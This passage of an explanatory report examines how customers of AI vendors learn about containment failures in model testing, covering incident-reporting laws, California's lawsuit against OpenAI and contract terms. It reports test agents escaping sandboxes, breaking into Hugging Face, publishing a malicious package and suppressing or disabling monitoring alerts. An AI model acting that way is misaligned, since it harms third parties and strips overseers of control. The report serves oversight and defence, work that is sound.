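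If OpenAI had filed a report, its customers would not have seen it. California exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblowers' reports from its public records law. Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security.

The public gets a yearly summary of the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due to the Legislature on 1 January 2027. The information will be anonymous and combined, so a customer might learn that the state reviewed two incidents, but not which vendors had them.

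The first summary could be very short. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state had received any reports, Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents but did not mention a filed report. The office had briefed developers on their duties only after the incidents and was still writing its procedures for responding.

Although customers can't receive information, they can submit it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a reporting portal that is open to the public as well as developers. A company that found a vendor's model in its systems could file a report there, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

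The quarterly summaries may be more useful to the state than incident reports, because a vendor must send them even when nothing has gone wrong. They summarise any assessment the vendor has made of catastrophic risk from "internal use" of its models. SB 53 does not define internal use, so a vendor could argue that testing a model does not count. A vendor that has not assessed its test environment may also have nothing on it to summarise.

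Whistleblowers could tell the state what a vendor leaves out. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report monthly, and generally inform directors and officers each quarter.

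SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The on-call staff who traced the alert of 27 June to a hacking test might qualify, since responding to alerts was their job. But they would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic, which would have been hard to infer from unusual network traffic. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. Neither SB 53's protection nor its internal channel covers an employee who warns a customer.

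### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was not yet in force in December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act closer to California's law and give New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules and enforce them.

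New York and California differ most in how quickly incidents must be reported. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, gives the deadlines as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Judging by the provisions that the insurance publisher IRMI sets out, both states require the same four items in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement and whether internal use was involved. IRMI also confirms that the RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue, so a customer could not enforce it.

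New York's rulemaking power may matter more to customers in the long run. A financial regulator is used to demanding detailed evidence from companies, and it could presumably ask for more than the four items. It could also receive less, because the new office may approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California's law has a similar option, and the federal standard would not have to include reporting to California.

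Illinois has enacted a law of the same type, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes in its comparison of the three states.

### What the EU gives to companies that build on a model

The EU's AI Act is unusual in giving some customers a right to information from the vendor. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. A furniture retailer whose staff use ChatGPT has no right to this documentation, but it becomes entitled to it as a "downstream provider" if it builds a shopping assistant on OpenAI's model and offers it under its own name.

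The documentation must help the company understand what the model can and can't do and meet its own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's design, its acceptable uses, the technical means of integrating it, and the data used to train and test it. The list doesn't include the test environment or past incidents. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask for more. For the most capable models, the AI Office's version must describe how the vendor evaluated the model and how it carried out adversarial testing.

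Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU rules cover more models. Providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

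The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify under the last of these, because the agents read private data. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Signatories have five days to report such a breach after they learn that their model was involved.

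Article 2 of the Act could undo much of this, because it exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that its research prototype was exempt because it was never on the market. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale and took part in the attack. A regulator might also reply that the test became a real-world one once the agents reached another company's servers, even though nobody had planned that.

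A downstream provider that suspects a violation can complain to the AI Office under Article 89, describing the facts, the provisions concerned and its reasons. This is difficult for a company that cannot see the vendor's test environment, but a published incident report could supply enough information for a complaint. The Commission can then demand documents or conduct its own evaluation of the model, but the company that complained has no right to see the evidence.

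These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to delay the separate rules for high-risk AI systems.

The date from which a deadline is counted matters more than whether the deadline is three, five or 15 days. This table shows the deadlines counted from each date on which OpenAI could be said to have known about the incident, assuming for the sake of argument that it was reportable under all three regimes.

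| Start of the clock | EU Code of Practice (5 days) | New York (72 hours) | California (15 days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May, first escape to the internet | 31 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June, alert traced to a hacking test | 2 July | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July, signs of an administrator-level break-in | 10 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, link to Hugging Face | 25 July | 23 July | 4 August |

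A report would arrive 12 days sooner under New York's deadline than under California's, and 55 days sooner if the deadline ran from 26 May instead of 20 July. A vendor would naturally argue for 20 July, because it had not connected its models with any harm to outsiders before then. With that starting date, even the fastest of these reports would have arrived after OpenAI's public notice of 21 July.

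### Federal access, breach notices and investors

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI and relies instead on a framework that an executive order called for in June 2026. Lawfare, a legal publication, described it in October as a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. A customer therefore can't tell what the government examines or whether that includes a vendor's test environment. The arrangement also depends on an upcoming release, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that did most of the damage in July.

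Data breach laws do require notice to customers, but they put the duty on whoever holds the data. California requires a business to notify residents within 30 days of discovering that an unauthorized person has obtained certain personal information about them. A business that stores such data for another company must tell that company about a breach immediately. The GDPR has a similar rule for vendors that handle personal data for a customer.

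These laws would have applied to OpenAI only if its agents had reached its customers' personal data, and OpenAI says they did not. Hugging Face has said that the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those datasets held personal data, Hugging Face might have had to send the notices, even though OpenAI's models caused the breach. KQED points out that California has no equivalent duty to tell the public about containment failures.

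Securities law protects investors, but anyone can read the disclosures it requires. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business and any important lawsuits. Once listed, it must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the information in them.

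If this rule had applied to OpenAI in July, the agents' takeover of its research cluster would probably have counted as a cybersecurity incident, but OpenAI would still have had to judge whether it was material. The two-week pause in training suggests that it was, though the lack of any effect on products or customer data suggests otherwise. An intrusion into someone else's systems, like those in Anthropic's tests, fits the rule less well because the vendor's own systems may never be in danger.

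Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, so its customers can now read the same risk disclosures as investors. Unlike a system card, a prospectus focuses on what could cost shareholders money. A small intrusion at another company might be immaterial to a business of Anthropic's size, even if it is serious for the company affected.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Both laws are much older than SB 53, and neither requires 50 casualties.

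Bonta makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". The second is that OpenAI misled people, including its own users, by assuring them that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The second claim should interest customers more, because under it a vendor would be legally answerable for general statements about its testing, even where no contract or AI law requires the vendor to make them.

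Xinhua reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. If that is right, customers had heard of at most about a third of them.

The figure comes from the state and depends heavily on what counts as losing control. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes the same allegation as agents escaping containment more than 80 times, which sounds worse. Some of the incidents may have been minor, such as an agent briefly reaching a forbidden web page, but others may not have been. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

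OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a fair point about the industry, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own tests. Pusateri also listed steps the company has taken since, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

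The state wants a court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI, but the total could be very large if it counted each misled customer instead.

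The case had barely begun in early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", which means it has not yet had to prove them.

Customers could still learn more from litigation than from any of the reporting laws. The state served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and less than seven weeks later the public learned of the 80 incidents. As the case proceeds, the state can demand internal messages, alert records and sworn testimony. These could show why the run continued after 27 June, which OpenAI has not fully explained and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine. But courts often let companies keep sensitive documents sealed, and a settlement could end the case before anyone testifies. Customers also can't choose what the state asks, because they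 are not parties to the lawsuit.

Boone also reports that Bonta cites an early October disclosure in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That may be closer to SB 53's fourth kind of incident than anything in July, because the agents were being used for work rather than evaluated.

### Whether to tell customers as well as governments

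California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the reports are kept secret because publishing them could endanger the public or make an incident harder to deal with. The July incident shows why this is a serious concern. OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown flaw in software that other companies also run, and publishing the details before the maker could fix it would have helped criminals.

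The other argument for secrecy is that a vendor may tell a regulator about a half-understood problem more readily if the report won't appear in the press or in a lawsuit. OpenAI's experience supports this. It published more about its failures than any law required, and Bonta then used some of its publications against it, which other vendors will have noticed.

Disclosure to governments alone works only if they get enough information and act on it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, broadly supports the law's approach but concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Bauer-Kahan thought the state would probably learn more from the companies' voluntary accounts than from SB 53.

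In July, public disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which a confidential report to an office in Sacramento probably could not have done.

Customers can act on information that would be of little use to an attacker. They can replace passwords, check their logs or delay a purchase. They mainly need to know when the incident happened, whether it touched their data, whether it involved a product they use and whether it is over. At an August legislative hearing on cybersecurity, Lindsay said that OpenAI had found "no evidence that OpenAI customer data was accessed or exfiltrated". Customers who did not follow the hearing had to wait another 16 days for a similar assurance in the company's written report.

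It therefore seems reasonable to send technical details to the government and a short notice to customers. California's form already includes a date and a plain description, and a vendor could usually share both without revealing how to repeat the attack. The threshold for notifying customers would have to be much lower than death or $1 billion of damage, but not so low that customers receive 80 notices and stop reading them. One possible trigger is a model under test entering a system that belongs to someone else or holds customers' data.

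The law would also need to require vendors to monitor their tests and search the records, because the incident deadlines in SB 53 and the Code of Practice start only when the vendor learns of an incident.

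## What buyers can negotiate, and what they can control themselves

A buyer can ask a vendor to promise in a contract that it will contain its tests and report failures, without waiting for legislation. Law firms have been advising clients to ask for this since July 2026. Whether the vendor agrees depends mostly on how much it wants the customer. A buyer can also act on its own to limit the damage a failure could do to it.

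### The terms that lawyers propose

Kohel makes the most direct proposals in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident*, a client note from the US law firm Saul Ewing. The note advises buyers to seek a warranty that the vendor tests its models in "audited and strictly contained environments", a higher limit on liability if containment fails, a clear rule on who pays for damage to other companies, and notice of a failure within 24 to 48 hours. On 30 June, three weeks before OpenAI's first notice, National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) had recommended some similar measures, including a right to leave the contract after a safety failure.

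| Term | What triggers it | How the buyer would find out | What the buyer gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Containment warranty | The test environment is not sealed as promised | From the vendor, an auditor or the press | Compensation for any loss it can prove |
| Notice within 24 to 48 hours | The vendor detects a containment failure | From the notice | Time to replace credentials and check its logs |
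| Higher liability cap | A breach costs the buyer more than the ordinary cap | From its own losses, if it can trace them to the vendor | Compensation up to a multiple of its fees |
| Cover for harm to third parties | Another company claims for damage | From the claim | The vendor pays the claim |
| Termination right | A safety or compliance failure | From the vendor or the press | An early exit, ideally with a refund and help in moving |

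A big advantage of a warranty is that it covers good-faith mistakes. If Anthropic had warranted in May that its test machines were offline, it would have been in breach even though it believed the statement. Vendors' lawyers will therefore want to add "to the vendor's knowledge". Buyers should resist this wording because, under it, Anthropic would not have been in breach even though its models were on the internet.

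The buyer would still have to show a loss. A customer that pays $200,000 a year might negotiate a cap of five times its fees, which would let it claim up to $1 million. But most of OpenAI's customers probably lost little more than staff time in July, so a higher cap wouldn't increase what they could recover. Higher caps may be more useful for giving the vendor a reason to prevent incidents than for compensating customers.

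A fixed payment would avoid the problem of proof. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, offers a model agreement for buyers, written by lawyers from companies including Capital One and Caterpillar. The agreement gives the customer a credit of 10% to 50% of monthly fees when the service is down too often. A buyer could ask for the same kind of credit for late notice of a containment failure.

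Cover for harm to third parties is useful mainly when the customer's own agent does the damage. Hugging Face had no reason to claim against OpenAI's customers over a test those customers knew nothing about. If a vendor's test model damages a customer's own systems, the customer could be in a weaker position than a stranger with no contract, because it has usually agreed to a cap on the vendor's liability and the vendor could argue that the cap covers this claim too. If the vendor is as confident in its containment as it says, it would cost the vendor little to agree that the cap does not apply to harm from its own tests.

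Anthropic's standard terms already let customers leave at any time, so negotiating termination rights is mainly useful for securing a refund of prepaid fees and enough time to switch vendors.

### A notice clause, tested on both vendors

Here is a notice clause in plain words, close to what Kohel proposes:

> If the vendor learns that a model under test has entered a computer system it was meant to stay out of, the vendor will tell the customer within 48 hours. The vendor will give the date of the event and say whether it exposed the customer's data, whether it involved a model the customer uses, and whether it is over.

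Anthropic had identified three incidents by 24 July, so its notice under this clause would have been due on 26 July, four days before it published its account. The earliest of those incidents dated from April, so even if Anthropic had complied, customers would have waited about three months to hear of it. A 24-hour deadline would have informed them only one day sooner. Anthropic found the January incident later, and customers would have waited about seven months to hear of that one.

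In a second note, Lowenstein Sandler, the law firm whose July note estimated OpenAI's delay, makes a related point about Anthropic's unread transcripts: logs that no one queries are useful only for reconstructing past events.

OpenAI is a harder test because some of its staff did have relevant information. If the vendor learned of the problem when the team made its observations in late May, customers should have been notified by about 28 May. If it learned from the alert of 27 June, the notice was due on 29 June, 12 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. But if a vendor learns something only when its leaders understand it, the deadline was 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed it publicly. The contract should therefore say whose knowledge counts, and "any employee or contractor" is the best wording for the buyer. Even then, someone on call would have had to recognise that a network alert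 triggered the contract's notice requirement.

Bridge and colleagues' clause requires notice within 24 hours of "discovery", which looks stricter, but its definitions exclude most of the 2026 events. The AI security incidents it lists include theft of a model's weights and manipulation of the model through its inputs, but not an attack by the model on someone else. It defines the "AI Model" as the one the customer buys, which excludes OpenAI's research prototype. The agreement does cover suspected breaches of any system that holds customer data, so the theft of secrets on 19 July might have counted, which is better than the vendors' standard terms. The agreement also offers a weaker fallback, with notice due 72 hours after the vendor's "confirmation". On 20 July OpenAI thought its models were *probably* the intruders, so it could have argued that it had not yet confirmed anything.

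The repair is to make the vendor look:

> The vendor will monitor every test in which a model can use tools, and will search the records of those tests at least once a month. Each month it will send the customer a signed statement of what it searched and what it found, even if it found nothing. It will hold any company that runs tests on its behalf to the same terms.

This is less burdensome than it sounds. Anthropic's search in July found three incidents within a day. A vendor could give every customer the same statement and report minor escapes in it rather than in 48-hour notices. That matters if California is right that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times.

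With these sentences added, Anthropic would probably have found the first of the April incidents by the end of May. It is less certain that it would have found the January incident, because the July search missed it and an earlier search might have too. At OpenAI, a statement due at the end of June would have required someone to ask what staff had seen that month, a few days after the alert. A careless company could sign without asking, but its statement would then be false, which is a much easier breach to prove than a failure to notice something.

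None of this helps a company that has no contract with the vendor. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies ask whether their agreements with model providers, evaluation firms and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and reach their own, even if they are not party to the vendor's arrangements. That is a sensible question for a company that buys from several of these providers, but some victims will have no agreement with any of them.

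### Buyers with the law behind them

EU banks, insurers and investment firms have the strongest negotiating position, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), sets many of the terms their technology contracts must contain. The key provision, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*, requires contracts for services that support a "critical or important" function to give the firm "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", which no other agreement may impede. The firm is responsible for securing these terms, so a vendor that refuses them gives up the firm's business for those functions.

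Suppose a German bank used an OpenAI model to screen payments for fraud, and asked for an inspection on 28 June, the same day as the furniture retailer. The bank would not have faced the retailer's limit of one inspection a year, and OpenAI could not simply have sent a summary instead. But Article 30 grants the right to audit so that the bank can monitor how the provider performs the contracted service. OpenAI could have replied, probably correctly, that its test containers and package service were not part of what the bank had contracted for.

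The reporting duties in Article 30 have the same limit. The vendor must help the bank with incidents related to the service it provides, and must report developments that could materially affect its ability to provide that service. These duties would clearly have covered Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June, but not an agent reaching the internet from a research machine in May, as long as the product kept running.

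A European Commission delegated regulation adds more detailed rules that give banks a better argument. Article 8, as set out in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, bars a bank from relying over time only on certificates and the vendor's own audit reports. While the bank uses them, it must make sure they cover the systems and key controls it has identified itself. In a SOC 2 audit, the vendor's management decides what is covered. The bank must also have a contractual right to request a wider scope, though this doesn't guarantee that it will get one. It could name the service that stores secrets for OpenAI's cloud systems as a key control, since customer-facing products may depend on it and agents under test obtained access to it on 19 July. This is probably as close as DORA comes to the testing environment.

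Supervisors can also oversee some technology companies directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of these companies on 18 November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* counts 19 of them, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, but that may change. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials meeting in Paris on 2 December indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct supervision. Seyfferth's *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (2026) reports the same expectation.

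A supervisor could ask questions that no single bank could, but it would be concerned with keeping financial services running, so it might examine a test environment only where that environment shares systems with the product. It may also have limited power over a vendor in another country. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The same doubts would apply to a laboratory in California.

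According to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), the European Banking Authority's new guidelines on outside suppliers, published on 18 September 2026, cover services other than information and communication technology. They therefore do not apply to a bank's contract for an AI model, which still falls under DORA.

American buyers have less to rely on. The federal banking regulators' joint guidance of June 2023 advises banks to consider negotiating audit rights and notice of incidents, but the guidance itself gives banks no rights they can enforce against a vendor. It focuses on the service the bank buys. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI also focuses on the purchased system, telling federal agencies to protect government data, avoid dependence on one vendor and monitor the system's performance. Both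 documents predate the 2026 incidents. The government has early access to unreleased models under a separate arrangement, which does not extend to ordinary agencies as customers.

### What buyers have asked for and obtained

Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so there is little public evidence of what buyers get. Kohel and Lowenstein Sandler recommend terms and questions but give no example of a vendor that has accepted a containment warranty.

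*AI Vendor Contracts Claim Broad Data Rights in 92%* (Blake, 2026) reports a March 2025 TermScout study, which found that 92% of AI vendors' contracts claimed rights to use data beyond what the service needed. That figure doesn't show which terms large buyers get removed, or whether any of those buyers asked about testing environments. It also depends on which vendors' contracts TermScout counted, so it is a poor guide to OpenAI or Anthropic, both of which say they do not train on business customers' data by default.

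A dispute over data retention is better evidence of buyers' power. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all conversations with its most powerful models for 30 days to detect misuse. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to companies who said many had an "almost allergic reaction". Microsoft restricted its employees' access to Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's 30-Day Data Policy Exposes Enterprise AI Governance Gaps*. OpenAI took advantage of the dispute by reminding businesses on 19 August that it offered zero data retention, under which the vendor does not keep their prompts and answers.

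Anthropic later conceded much of this. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that will let customers keep the retained data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers and talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1.

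Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that this feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market. It doesn't show that a small retailer could have won the same change. But large buyers can get a vendor to make changes when many of them object at once and a competitor is ready to take their business, as they did over their own data. Neither vendor has announced anything that suggests these buyers have pressed as hard over how vendors test models.

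In that negotiation, Anthropic consulted the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Eight members worked on the conditions for using the models inside such a bank. Competing banks can evidently agree on a common list of demands to an AI vendor, and their next list could include containment during testing.

### Why vendors resist inspection, and what buyers can offer

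Bridge and colleagues warn that vendors strongly resist on-site audits, citing competition, liability to third parties and disruption. Some of these reasons are good.

The most obvious problem is the number of requests. If 5,000 customers each used a yearly right to a two-day inspection, the vendor would host 10,000 days of inspections a year, or about 40 at once on every working day, and no laboratory could operate like that. Pooled audits, in which several customers share one inspection, solve most of this problem, and DORA's rules expressly permit them. Customers also split the cost. The outside investigation of the OpenAI incident used about $400,000 of computing credits, which is a lot for a retailer but would be $4,000 each if 100 banks split it.

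Pooling has a legal limit in Europe. *DORA 252*, an answer from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, addresses whether customers that own their provider can replace their individual audits with a regular joint audit by an independent firm they approve together. It allows pooled audits but leaves each firm's management responsible for the auditor, scope, method and frequency. Each firm must also keep the right to conduct its own audit. A vendor that agrees to a pooled audit therefore can't be certain that individual requests will stop, although most customers would presumably be glad to avoid the expense.

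Security is a more serious objection, because people who inspect a test environment may learn how to attack it and may see unreleased models. A shared auditor is the natural answer here too, since the vendor can vet one firm far more thoroughly than thousands of customers' representatives. But customers then have to trust the auditor's judgement, as METR's readers do when Anthropic has redacted most of the best evidence.

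Vendors also worry about exposing other customers' secrets. This is a strong argument against inspecting a production environment but a rather weak one against inspecting a test environment, because Anthropic says its evaluations run on machines with no access to customer data. If a vendor says this and still raises the objection, the buyer has reason to ask whether the test machines can in fact reach customer data. Where inspection would expose other customers' secrets, DORA lets the parties agree on another form of assurance, but this doesn't settle every conflict. EIOPA's *DORA 134* records a complaint that Finnish telecom operators could not lawfully give customers "unrestricted" access, because Finnish law restricts who may see communications data. EIOPA rejected the question because its question service does not handle challenges to the law itself.

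Then there is skill. Most buyers could not tell a well-sealed container from a badly sealed one, and three specialists with generous help from OpenAI nearly missed most of an attack. Buyers who cannot inspect can still send fixed questions and ask a senior officer of the vendor to sign the answers. These would be a reasonable start:

- Can any machine used for hacking tests reach the internet, directly or through another server? Who last tried it, and when?
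- Does any research system hold credentials for a system that stores customers' data?
- Which outside companies test your models with reduced safeguards?
- Which tests ran without monitoring in the last three months?
- When did you last search your test records for escapes, how many records did you search, and what did you find?

The second half of the opening question is the more useful part, because to answer it in May, Anthropic would have had to try the connection or admit that nobody had. Anthropic now expects its outside testers to check the sandbox before each evaluation, so a vendor that follows this practice should have the answer ready.

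Signed answers are weaker than an audit because the buyer still has only the vendor's word. But they take so little work that even a small customer can ask for them, and the vendor can write one set for all its customers.

### Data and retention

Buyers control the remaining measures themselves. The simplest is to send the vendor less data. A retailer that strips names and addresses out of complaints before a model summarises them exposes less personal data if a model under test ever gets into the vendor's customer systems. Shorter retention periods also reduce exposure, because an intruder cannot read conversations the vendor has already deleted. Retention settings do not cover some of the data a vendor holds, such as account details and any files the customer chooses to store.

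Some large companies go further and restrict which AI models their staff may use and for which tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays a September 2026 report in The Information. The companies reportedly feared that vendors would learn from their intellectual property, not that models would escape. But the same restrictions also limit the damage from an escaped model. Palantir's chief executive had also publicly warned other companies against relying on the leading labs, but Palantir sells AI software itself, so its example is not a neutral recommendation.

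Anthropic's new safeguards give customers more control over retained data while keeping monitoring in place. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials, and send warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic employees need not see these warnings. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. The checks for stolen credentials are the most relevant part for a buyer worried about escaped models.

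The monitoring covers only customers' use of Claude, so a bank that adopts it will know much more about what its employees and agents do with the model but will learn nothing new about what the model did during Anthropic's own testing.

### Credentials, agents and downloaded software

In the 2026 incidents, the models mostly got in through ordinary weaknesses. OpenAI's models used exposed credentials and an application that one of Modal's customers had left open. A company can search for its own leaked credentials and open applications now, whichever vendor it uses. Lowenstein Sandler recommends checking for open applications and listing every agent in use, the credentials each one holds and the tools it can operate.

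Short-lived, narrow credentials limit the harm from an agent the company runs itself. An agent that answers questions about orders needs to read the order database, but not to change prices or read the payroll. Lowenstein Sandler also advises companies to test whether they can switch an agent off quickly and to review its permissions regularly.

Downloaded software needs similar care. In the Anthropic incident that reached 15 real systems, a Claude model published a malicious package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. A company that waits a day before installing newly published packages would not have received it. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so the company needs a way to make exceptions. A wait wouldn't have helped the security company that was hit, because its scanner installs new packages to check them.

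### Second suppliers and self-hosted models

A second supplier protects a buyer against losing the service. When the US government's order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers went without them for nearly three weeks. A contractual right to keep using a particular version, which Bridge and colleagues suggest should last at least 12 months, would hardly have overridden that order. A company that had tested its application on another vendor's model could have switched within hours.

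Using a second vendor is poor protection against containment failures, though. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such failures in the same months, and a company that sends its data to both has two vendors' test environments to worry about. The sensible compromise is probably to keep the second application tested and ready while sending it little real data.

Running a model on the company's own machines removes the vendor from daily operation, but someone has to maintain the model. Rob Gregory, security chief of the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini, "You're trading control for responsibility". Semafor describes open models, many of them Chinese, that companies can download and run without sending data back to a lab. They are cheaper and improving quickly, but the best are still some months behind the leading commercial models.

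Self-hosting leaves some of the original problem in place. The buyer knows no more about where the developer tested the model than about OpenAI's test environment. Bad behavior learned in training remains in the downloaded model. The model may also come from Hugging Face, although that company found no tampering with its public models in July.

A small self-hosted model is worth having for emergencies, even if a company prefers commercial models for everything else. When commercial models refused to analyse the July break-in, Hugging Face's investigators completed the analysis with an open model on their own infrastructure. Kohel recommends that other companies prepare the same alternative and check whether their insurance covers losses from an escaped model.

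### Rehearsing an incident

National Law Review advises companies to write and test plans for AI incidents. Its examples from June include a vendor training on customer data without permission, but not a model escaping from a test. Lowenstein Sandler suggests a drill in which the company does not know at first that the activity began in its own systems.

Buyers can use the July incident as the script for a vendor-incident drill. The team starts with only what a customer could read on 16 July, that an unidentified AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and decides which tokens to replace and which logs to read. It then gets OpenAI's notice of 21 July, which does not mention customer data, and decides whether to keep sending data to OpenAI, what to ask, and whom to tell. A week later in the scenario, it learns about four more accounts on services, not all of which OpenAI has named.

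A company that runs this exercise will quickly find out whether it knows which credentials it keeps on other platforms, who may suspend a supplier, and how long the business can manage without the model. It can then fix any gaps before the next notice arrives.
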